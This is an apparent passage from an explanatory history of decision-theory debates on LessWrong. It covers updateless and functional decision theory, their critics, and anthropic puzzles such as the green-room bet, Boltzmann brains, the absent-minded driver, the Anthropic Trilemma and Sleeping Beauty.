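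Yudkowsky answered that TDT was never meant for cases where the other players respond to *how* your agent decides, which was the regress he had listed in July. He wondered whether Omega's AIs might do better to defect whenever you send a CDT agent, to discourage you from sending one. But then you might commit to sending one anyway, and he did not know who would get to commit first.

TDT and UDT both require an agent to consider what would happen if it took actions that its code may rule out. Anna Salamon outlined a series of posts on this problem on 25 August. In September she argued that Pearl's graphs help explain what "could" and "would" mean for such an agent, but still leave at least three ways to define those words. For example, changing the physical act gives CDT, and changing the output of the abstract computation gives TDT.

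### Choosing a whole policy

In February 2010 Wei Dai found a fault in his own theory. It appears when Omega copies you and numbers the copies 1 and 2. Each copy must choose A or B without talking to the other. If they choose differently, each gets $10, and otherwise they get nothing.

Copy 1 considers what choosing A would imply about copy 2's choice. If it implies that copy 2 also chooses A, then by symmetry choosing B implies that copy 2 chooses B, and both options are worth nothing. If it implies that copy 2 chooses B, both options are worth $10, and copy 1 may as well choose A. But copy 2 can reason the same way and also choose A, so neither gets anything.

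Wei Dai fixed this with UDT 1.1, in which the agent first chooses a complete mapping from inputs to outputs, then looks up the output for the input it received. There are four mappings here, and two of them give the copies different answers. Those two are tied, but the copies run the same code, so they break the tie in the same way. If they choose "1 takes A, 2 takes B", each follows its own part and gets $10. LessWrong's wiki entry *Updateless Decision Theory* (2025) now defines the theory this way, as choosing the policy that looks best given the agent's prior beliefs.

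The repair works because the copies share both their code and their goals. Wei Dai doubted that logical correlation would always lead agents with different preferences to a fair outcome if it was not enough to coordinate two copies of one agent.

### Functional decision theory and its critics

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, a colleague at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, later tried to win over academic philosophers. Their 2017 paper, *Functional Decision Theory*, presented a successor to TDT, abbreviated FDT, in which the agent chooses the output of its decision function that would lead to the best outcome. An FDT agent treats an observation as an input to this function and does not use it to rule out worlds before choosing.

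Yudkowsky and Soares illustrated the difference with a version of Newcomb's problem in which both boxes are transparent. The predictor puts $1 million in box B only if it predicts that you will leave the $1,000 when you see both boxes full. An FDT agent who sees both boxes full takes only the million. CDT and EDT agents would take both, so they almost never see a full box B. Yudkowsky and Soares argued that if it is rational to bind yourself in advance to leaving the $1,000, it is rational to act as though you had.

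The main drawback they named was that, to compare its options, the agent must suppose that its function returns something it does not return, which is as impossible as 6,288 + 1,048 not equaling 7,336. They thought this difficulty was technical, since mathematicians reason comfortably about conjectures that may turn out to be false.

The philosopher Wolfgang Schwarz refereed the paper for a journal that rejected it, and published his objections in *On Functional Decision Theory*. Mathematicians reason from false suppositions, he wrote, but they accept everything that follows, including contradictions. If FDT in fact recommends one box, supposing that it recommends two would let you prove that box B is empty, that it is full and that it contains a round square. The comparison with open conjectures only partly answers this objection, because it covers only an agent that has not yet worked out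 what it will choose.

Schwarz also thought the theory's advice was sometimes insane. Suppose a blackmailer will ruin you unless you make a single payment of $1. An FDT agent refuses, because people who refuse are less likely to attract blackmailers. Schwarz replied that you are already being blackmailed, so you can no longer avoid it. He accepted that FDT agents would face less blackmail, but among people who receive the demand, those who pay do far better. He admitted that neither side could prove its verdict from neutral premises. The counterfactual mugging raises the same disagreement. Among agents who have already seen heads, those who refuse are richer, but before the flip, agents who would pay can expect to end up richer.

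Schwarz's most original example has no predictor. A man knows that having children will make him miserable. His father probably faced the same choice and followed FDT. If following FDT meant not having children, the man would probably not exist. He values existing even in misery, so under FDT he should have children. Schwarz concluded that FDT agents in this position lead much worse lives than CDT agents. That is true of those who exist, but a defender could say that the comparison ignores the value the man places on existing.

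Schwarz suggested that a simpler way to build agents that cooperate and resist blackmail is to keep CDT and give them some concern for others and some pride. This would cover many ordinary cases, but his agent would still take both of Omega's boxes.

### The cost of never updating

More recent criticism has come from people who work on UDT. Wei Dai wrote in *UDT shows that decision theory is more puzzling than ever* (2023) that he was no longer sure the theory was on the right track. His list of open problems included the case where a few CDT agents do better in a population of mostly TDT agents, and how humans, who can't read their own source code, should judge what their choices are correlated with. He knew of no definitive solution to any of the problems. By then he had mostly stopped working on decision theory.

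Abram Demski, a researcher who has worked on UDT for years, illustrated the drawback of ignoring evidence in *In Defense of Open-Minded UDT* (2024). Omega asks you for $100 because of a lost coin flip, and you pay. It then returns every week, forever, with the same request about the same flip. Had the coin landed the other way, Omega would have brought you $10,000 every week. If paying was right the first time, the same calculation applies the hundredth time, so a UDT agent keeps paying for the sake of a world where the coin landed the other way, even after knowing for years that it didn't.

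Demski thought the trouble went beyond muggings. An agent might start out giving even odds to living on Earth or in a world of lizards who richly reward anyone whose policy is to update. If the reward is large enough, the agent will refuse to pay Omega even on Earth, where the lizards don't exist. An agent that has to learn about its world must start with some belief in many strange possibilities, any of which could distort its behaviour in this way. Demski tentatively proposed letting the agent update on each fact eventually, but slowly enough that it would still pay most muggers.

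The obvious objection is that such an agent would want to rewrite itself to stop updating. Demski replied that he knew of no theorem showing that a UDT agent would not rewrite itself either. *Understanding Trust* (Demski, Hsia and Rapoport, 2025) has since sketched basic results of this kind for several versions of UDT. The learning problem remains, and the wiki entry *Open-Minded Updatelessness*, which Demski edited in May 2026, still describes UDT as something that "in some senses, does not learn".

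Yudkowsky disputed part of this criticism in a comment on Martín Soto's *Updatelessness doesn't solve most problems* (2024). He wrote that an updateless agent never has to avoid information, because it can learn anything and then respond as its earlier self would have wanted. Soto agreed, but thought the difficulty was deciding beforehand which actions should depend on which facts. An agent that adapts to what others do can avoid needless fights, but others can exploit it by committing first. Agents that start with different beliefs will make this tradeoff differently, and if two commit to aggression, they will end up in conflict.

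Other researchers have tried to get the benefits of UDT while keeping CDT. Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024), in *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, began with the idea that a player in Newcomb's problem might be a simulation run by the predictor. If you give that a probability of one half, taking only box B is worth $499,500 more than taking both, even by CDT's reasoning, because the simulated choice causes the predictor to fill the box. They proved that, in a wide range of such problems, CDT permits the policy you would have chosen beforehand, though it may permit others too, as long as the predictor's behaviour does not jump as your own probabilities change. The method only works if the agent assigns the right probability to being the simulation, and in September 2009 LessWrong's members were arguing about how to assign such probabilities.

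## September: what to believe and do when there are copies of you

Cooper and colleagues give an example in which it is hard to say how likely you are to be a simulation. Newcomb's predictor flips a fair coin. On heads, it fills box B or leaves it empty at random. On tails, it simulates you and fills the box if the simulation takes only B. You are now looking at the boxes. The coin is fair, and on tails you are equally likely to be the simulation or the real player, so the chance that you are the simulation seems to be 1/4. But you could also count players. Heads produces one and tails produces two, so over many games one player in three is a simulation.

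Anthropic reasoning means drawing conclusions from the fact that you exist as an observer, or from which observer you are. The two answers follow from its two best-known rules, which Armstrong (2011) compares in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you give each possible world its ordinary probability and then treat yourself as a random pick from the observers in that world. Under the Self-Indication Assumption (SIA), you treat yourself as a random pick from all the observers who might exist, which makes worlds with many observers more likely. SSA also needs a "reference class", the set of observers you might have been, and there is no agreed way to choose it.

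The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued against SIA with a story about a presumptuous philosopher. In the story, physicists have narrowed the search for a final theory to two candidates, and the second implies a trillion times as many observers as the first. They are about to run a cheap experiment to decide between them. The presumptuous philosopher tells them not to bother, because the second theory is already a trillion times more likely.

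Puzzles like this had first led Wei Dai to UDT, and he wrote about the story on 3 September 2009 (*Timeline of Wei Dai publications*). He supposed that the experiment costs a dollar, and that if the physicists skip it and the first theory is true, a power plant built on the wrong physics will kill someone. A UDT agent never updates, so it leaves both theories at 50 percent. But its algorithm runs about a trillion times as often if the second theory is true, so skipping the experiment saves a trillion people a dollar each for every person it kills. Under UDT, the question of what to believe becomes whether many tiny benefits can outweigh a death. Wei Dai had gone back and forth between adjusting his morals to fit his beliefs and adjusting his beliefs to fit his morals.

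### The green rooms

Yudkowsky followed this with two posts on successive days. The second, "Outlawing Anthropics", used the 256th binary digit of pi, which nobody in the story has looked up, as a coin flip. On heads, 18 of your 20 copies wake in green rooms and two in red rooms. On tails, the numbers are reversed. If you wake in a green room, ordinary updating makes you 90 percent confident of heads, because a copy is nine times as likely to see green on heads as on tails.

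Yudkowsky then asks every copy in a green room whether to accept a bet. If they all say yes, each copy in a green room gains $1 and each copy in a red room loses $3. You care about all your copies equally.

| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Gains in green rooms | 18 × $1 | 2 × $1 |
| Losses in red rooms | 2 × $3 | 18 × $3 |
| Total | +$12 | −$52 |

In the green room, the bet looks worth 0.9 × $12 − 0.1 × $52 = +$5.60, so you say yes. Before the experiment, it was worth 0.5 × $12 − 0.5 × $52 = −$20, so you wanted your copies to say no. You also knew then that some copies would see green and become 90 percent confident. If you could have rewritten yourself, you would have stopped your copies from updating, so this way of deciding is not reflectively consistent.

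Yudkowsky first suspected that he was counting the gains to the copies in green rooms twice, so he tried an agent that cares only about the number of paperclips in the world. If its copies in green rooms all say yes, he creates one paperclip on heads and destroys three on tails. If they disagree, he destroys five. Beforehand, saying yes is worth 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 3 = −1 paperclip. To a copy in a green room, it looks worth 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 3 = +0.6. The conflict remains even though nobody personally gains or loses anything.

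UDT refuses both bets because it chooses the answer that looks best at the original 50 percent probability. Bostrom suggested another way to refuse when Yudkowsky described the problem to him. Each copy keeps its 90 percent probability of heads but takes only a share of the responsibility. On heads, it is one of 18 copies that together create one paperclip, and on tails, it is one of two that together destroy three. Saying yes is then worth 0.9 × 1/18 − 0.1 × 3/2 = −0.1 paperclips.

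Yudkowsky's first reaction to this was "Ewwww", but it works. Updating makes heads nine times as likely as tails because heads puts nine times as many copies in green rooms, and dividing the responsibility cancels that factor. The method values the money bet at −$2, a tenth of its value beforehand. Oddly, each copy must count itself as one eighteenth responsible for a choice that it knows all the others will make too.

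### The same problem with marbles

A commenter called Psy-Kosh asked why the problem needed copies, and proposed a version in which 20 people agree on a strategy beforehand. A coin flip then selects either a bucket with 18 green marbles and two red ones or a bucket with 18 red and two green. Each person draws a marble without seeing anyone else's. Everyone with a green marble then votes on Yudkowsky's bet, which goes ahead if they all say yes.

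Anyone who draws green should be 90 percent sure that the bucket is mostly green, but the group should still agree beforehand to say no. Yudkowsky at first thought Psy-Kosh meant a single random draw. Once he understood the problem, he called it "an extremely good point" and added a note about it to his post.

The marbles show that the conflict comes from letting the evidence determine who votes, not from copying or consciousness. On tails, the two people with green marbles have misleading evidence, and they alone decide for all 20. If each person with a green marble instead makes a separate bet that wins $1 on heads and loses $3 on tails, the group wins $18 half the time and loses $6 half the time. That is an average gain of $6, so people should say yes both before and after they draw. One reader made much the same point about the original problem: the calculation in the green room would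 be right if every copy there had its own bet.

Psy-Kosh concluded that 90 percent is the right belief, but that the rules of this bet require you to choose as if you didn't believe it. That seems right for the marble problem, though it doesn't explain how an agent should recognise such cases in general.

Hanson doubted that anthropic updating was to blame. He wrote that game theory is full of plans that people no longer want to carry out when the time comes, and that Yudkowsky should try the usual remedies first. Wei Dai answered that he himself was blaming Bayesian updating in general. Hanson's example was a victim who would like to threaten to punish a cheat but gains nothing by punishing once the cheating is done. A UDT agent would punish if the cheat could have predicted the punishment. But Wei Dai admitted that the cheat might reason the same way and cheat anyway, expecting the victim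 to foresee this and not bother punishing.

### Boltzmann brains

Yudkowsky had explained the day before, in "Forcing Anthropics", why he could not accept one possible conclusion, that agents should stop making anthropic updates.

The physicist Ludwig Boltzmann suggested that our orderly universe might be a chance fluctuation in a much larger, disordered one. But a single brain, complete with false memories, is far more likely to form by chance than billions of light years of stars. A *Boltzmann brain* is an observer that forms this way and falls apart a moment later.

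You probably want to answer that you can't be one, because almost all such brains would experience something like television static, and your orderly experience would be an incredible coincidence if you were one. That answer is an anthropic update, since it counts how many observers would see what you see. If you refuse to count them, you can ask only whether *somebody* would have your experience, and a large enough chaos guarantees that somebody would. The chaos is also a simpler hypothesis than all of known physics. You should then expect the world to dissolve in the next instant, and no number of successful predictions would change your mind.

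Yudkowsky therefore had one argument that agents would want to stop updating and another that they couldn't safely stop. Wei Dai replied that an AI running UDT would not conclude that it was or wasn't a Boltzmann brain, because it would always be both. It would notice that it could do nearly all its good in the places where it was an ordinary observer. That is a sensible basis for acting, but it leaves open what you should expect to see next.

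Yudkowsky asked whether some form of inference could reject the Boltzmann hypothesis without any reasoning about subjectivity. One reader suggested Solomonoff induction, a formal method of prediction that favours whatever a short computer program could generate. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) develops a similar answer. It argues that the problem would arise even in a universe without Boltzmann brains, because no evidence can show that your memories are genuine unless you start with some bias towards order. It cites results by Hutter and Müller that observers who start with Solomonoff's bias will consider themselves ordinary even if they know that Boltzmann brains are everywhere. This conclusion depends entirely on the bias, but science needs some such bias anyway, so assuming it seems reasonable.

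### The absent-minded driver

On 16 September, Wei Dai (2009) posted *The Absent-Minded Driver*, about a puzzle from game theory in which the "copies" are one forgetful person at different times. A driver's route has two exits that look the same, and at the second he won't remember passing the first. He gets 0 for leaving at the first exit, 4 for leaving at the second and 1 for driving past both.

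If he continues with probability *p* each time, his expected payoff is *p*² + 4*p*(1 − *p*), which is highest at *p* = 2/3, at about 1.33. But when he reaches an exit, he may wonder which one it is. He always reaches the first and reaches the second with probability *p*, so the chance that he is at the first seems to be 1/(1 + *p*). Averaging the expected payoffs from the two exits gives (8*p* − 6*p*²)/(1 + *p*), which is highest at about *p* = 0.53. A driver who follows this earns only about 1.28 on average. The commenter who worked this out explained that the formula counts trips past both exits twice, though each trip pays only once.

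A driver following UDT chooses a plan for the whole trip, which is to continue at each exit with probability 2/3, without considering which exit he is at. Robert Aumann, a Nobel laureate in economics, and two colleagues had proposed a more complicated rule that still uses the probability of being at each exit. Wei Dai wondered why they hadn't told the driver to recompute his original plan. One of his guesses was that they wanted advice for humans and weren't thinking of an AI that can change its own decision theory.

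The comment about double counting impressed Yudkowsky so much that he wondered whether a blog with voting was better than journals for researching decision theory. Wei Dai objected that finding the error was not the hard part. He wanted a method that makes the right choices and also works as an account of belief. He thought UDT did only the first, because it didn't give the driver an opinion about where he is, and the driver surely ought to have one. In 2016, Yudkowsky added a note agreeing that he had missed the point.

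### The Anthropic Trilemma

The last of these puzzles concerns only what you should expect to experience, with no bet between copies. If one copy of you will see red and another green, it seems natural to give each a 50 percent chance. It also seems that three copies who see red should count for more than one who sees green. *The Anthropic Trilemma* (Yudkowsky, 2009) uses these two ideas to devise a way to win the lottery.

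You are a computer program with a lottery ticket that has a one-in-a-billion chance of winning. You pause yourself before the draw. If the ticket loses, you wake up as usual. If it wins, your computer wakes a trillion copies of you for ten seconds, long enough to see that you won, and then merges them back into one. A trillion times a billionth is 1,000, so the odds are about 1,000 to 1 that the next thing you experience is winning. You can't feel the merger, so you would apparently remain a winner afterwards.

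Yudkowsky considered five responses and found a problem with each:

1. You can accept the conclusion. Anyone with enough computing power could then steer their own experience towards whatever outcome they liked, although nobody watching would see them win more often than anyone else.
2. Bostrom suggested that you should expect to have won after five seconds, but to have lost after fifteen. This breaks the rules of probability. Someone who has won at five seconds will almost certainly still have won at fifteen, so the later chance can't fall from 99.9 percent to one in a billion.
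3. You can deny that any future person is really you. You then have no more reason to expect to be yourself in five seconds than to be Britney Spears. Even a completely selfish person could jump off a cliff without worrying, because someone else would hit the ground.
4. You can deny that extra copies add any weight. In a large universe this brings back the Boltzmann brains, since your experience would count the same however rare it was. It may not stop the trick either, because each copy could see a slightly different scene and forget the difference before the merger.
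5. You can look to quantum mechanics for a better rule. When a quantum state branches, the branches divide its original weight between them, and merging adds the weights up again, so the trick would gain nothing. But nobody knew how to apply this to computers, where you can always add another processor.

The fifth response is the most appealing because it keeps both ordinary probability and the idea of a personal future, but it also explains the least, since Yudkowsky had no reason why copied programs should follow the quantum rule.

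Wei Dai had asked a mailing list a "copying related probability question" in September 1997, in a discussion that also included Yudkowsky and Bostrom, and was amused to find them still discussing such questions 12 years later. He now thought that anticipation and the sense of continuing through time were products of evolution that would become harmful once people could copy and merge minds. UDT uses neither, so the trilemma does not arise for a UDT agent.

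He also saw why people could not simply switch to UDT. Much of what we want concerns what we expect to experience, and there is no obvious way to translate that into UDT's preferences over whole worlds. Suppose someone is going to torture you in an hour. Should you spend the hour making copies who will escape the torture, so that you can expect to be one of them? You would need to answer that before you could write down the preferences UDT requires. Wei Dai considered choosing whatever evolution would favour, but that depends on which part of reality you look at. In a world where the winning lottery numbers always spell out the digits of pi, evolution would favour people who expect them to.

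He also had a more practical idea for people who did not want to give up their sense of continuity. They could make a copy of themselves that runs UDT, give it most of their money and live under its protection.

### What came later

In February 2011 Stuart Armstrong returned to the lottery in *Revisiting the anthropic trilemma I*. He proposed replacing questions about anticipation with questions such as whether you would give up a chocolate bar now so that one of your copies could have two. His anthropic decision theory, which he describes as a version of UDT for anthropic problems, takes the same approach.

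His main example is the Sleeping Beauty problem. Researchers put Beauty to sleep and flip a fair coin. On heads, they wake her on Monday only. On tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of it and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, how likely should she think it is that the coin landed heads? SSA gives 1/2 and SIA gives 1/3, and philosophers call the defenders of these answers "halfers" and "thirders".

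Armstrong asks instead how much Beauty should pay, each time she wakes, for a coupon worth £1 on tails. If she wants the largest total for all her awakenings, her expected gain from buying at £*x* is ½ × 2(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so she should pay up to about 67p, as a thirder would. If she cares about the average per awakening, her expected gain is ½(1 − *x*) − ½*x*, so she should pay up to 50p, as a halfer would. Both calculations use only the coin's ordinary odds. If she is selfish, the answer depends on whether she counts the other Beauty as herself.

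Beauty's awakenings all make the same choice because they are identical. When agents differ, Armstrong has them look for a statement about how their choices are related that becomes true if they all believe it, and then act on that statement. He leaves open how such agents should divide their gains, a problem close to the one Hanson's pie raised in 2009.

Some readers thought this approach avoided the real question. One argued that if you went through many copying experiments, you would see some outcomes more often than others, and a theory ought to predict those frequencies. But *Realism about the external world* (2026) argues that nobody else could check such a prediction. An outside observer sees one person before the copying and several afterwards, and physics doesn't determine which of them you should expect to be.

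In 2021 a reader asked Wei Dai what he thought of the trilemma 12 years on. He replied that he was "not really aware of any significant progress". He thought it better to work on ensuring that people could still solve such problems in future. Armstrong's theory had been available for a decade by then, but it starts from an agent's preferences, and Wei Dai's difficulty was working out what those should be.

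Others still defend anthropic updating. DiGiovanni (2024), in *In defense of anthropically updating EDT*, answers the objection that an agent who combines such updating with EDT will accept bets that guarantee a loss. In one case, bookmakers offer Beauty two kinds of bet. On Sunday, they offer one that wins slightly more than $15 on heads and loses slightly less than $15 on tails. Each time she wakes, they offer another that loses just under $20 on heads and wins just over $5 on tails. If she follows EDT and SIA, she takes every bet and loses about $5 whichever way the coin lands.

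DiGiovanni replies that if Beauty can commit herself on Sunday, she will commit to taking only the first bet. If she can't, he argues, the later bet is a good one given what she believes when she wakes, and the other outcome of the coin no longer matters. He also finds it strange that her beliefs about a coin should depend on her decision theory or on how much she cares about her copies. His reply is a good reason to keep the 90 percent in the green room, but a less persuasive reason to accept Yudkowsky's bet, because Yudkowsky's complaint was about agents that would pay to bind themselves against their own later choices.

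The dispute over Sleeping Beauty also continues. *Foundational puzzles on quantum universality* (2026) supports 1/3, arguing that being awake is evidence, since an outsider who came across Beauty awake would also lower the chance of heads to 1/3. *Sleeping Beauty in One or Many Worlds* (2026) defends 1/2. It answers a well-known betting argument against halfers by rejecting CDT, which treats Beauty's choice on the other day as independent of her choice now. *Sleeping Kelly* (2025) instead changes Beauty's goal to making her wealth grow as fast as possible. Her plan on Sunday then agrees with her choices on waking, and nobody can trap her into a certain loss.

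*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule for beliefs that avoids the presumptuous philosopher problem. The rule multiplies the chance that someone with exactly your memories exists by the chance that you would be that person if you were picked at random from everyone. A larger population raises the first number and lowers the second, so only the *proportion* of people like you matters. For example, suppose Alice has spent her life in a cell and considers every split of population between Wales and the United States equally likely. If she then learns only that she was born in Wales, her probability that Wales has the larger population rises from 1/2 to 3/4.

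Brewer and colleagues argue that the choice of reference class makes no real difference as long as the class is large enough, though they leave the formal theory for later. Their rule would give a copy in Yudkowsky's green room 90 percent confidence in heads, because 18 of the 20 copies see green if the coin lands heads. It would leave the presumptuous philosopher's two theories at even odds if people like him were equally common under both. The rule covers only belief, so the copy would still have to work out how to answer the bet.
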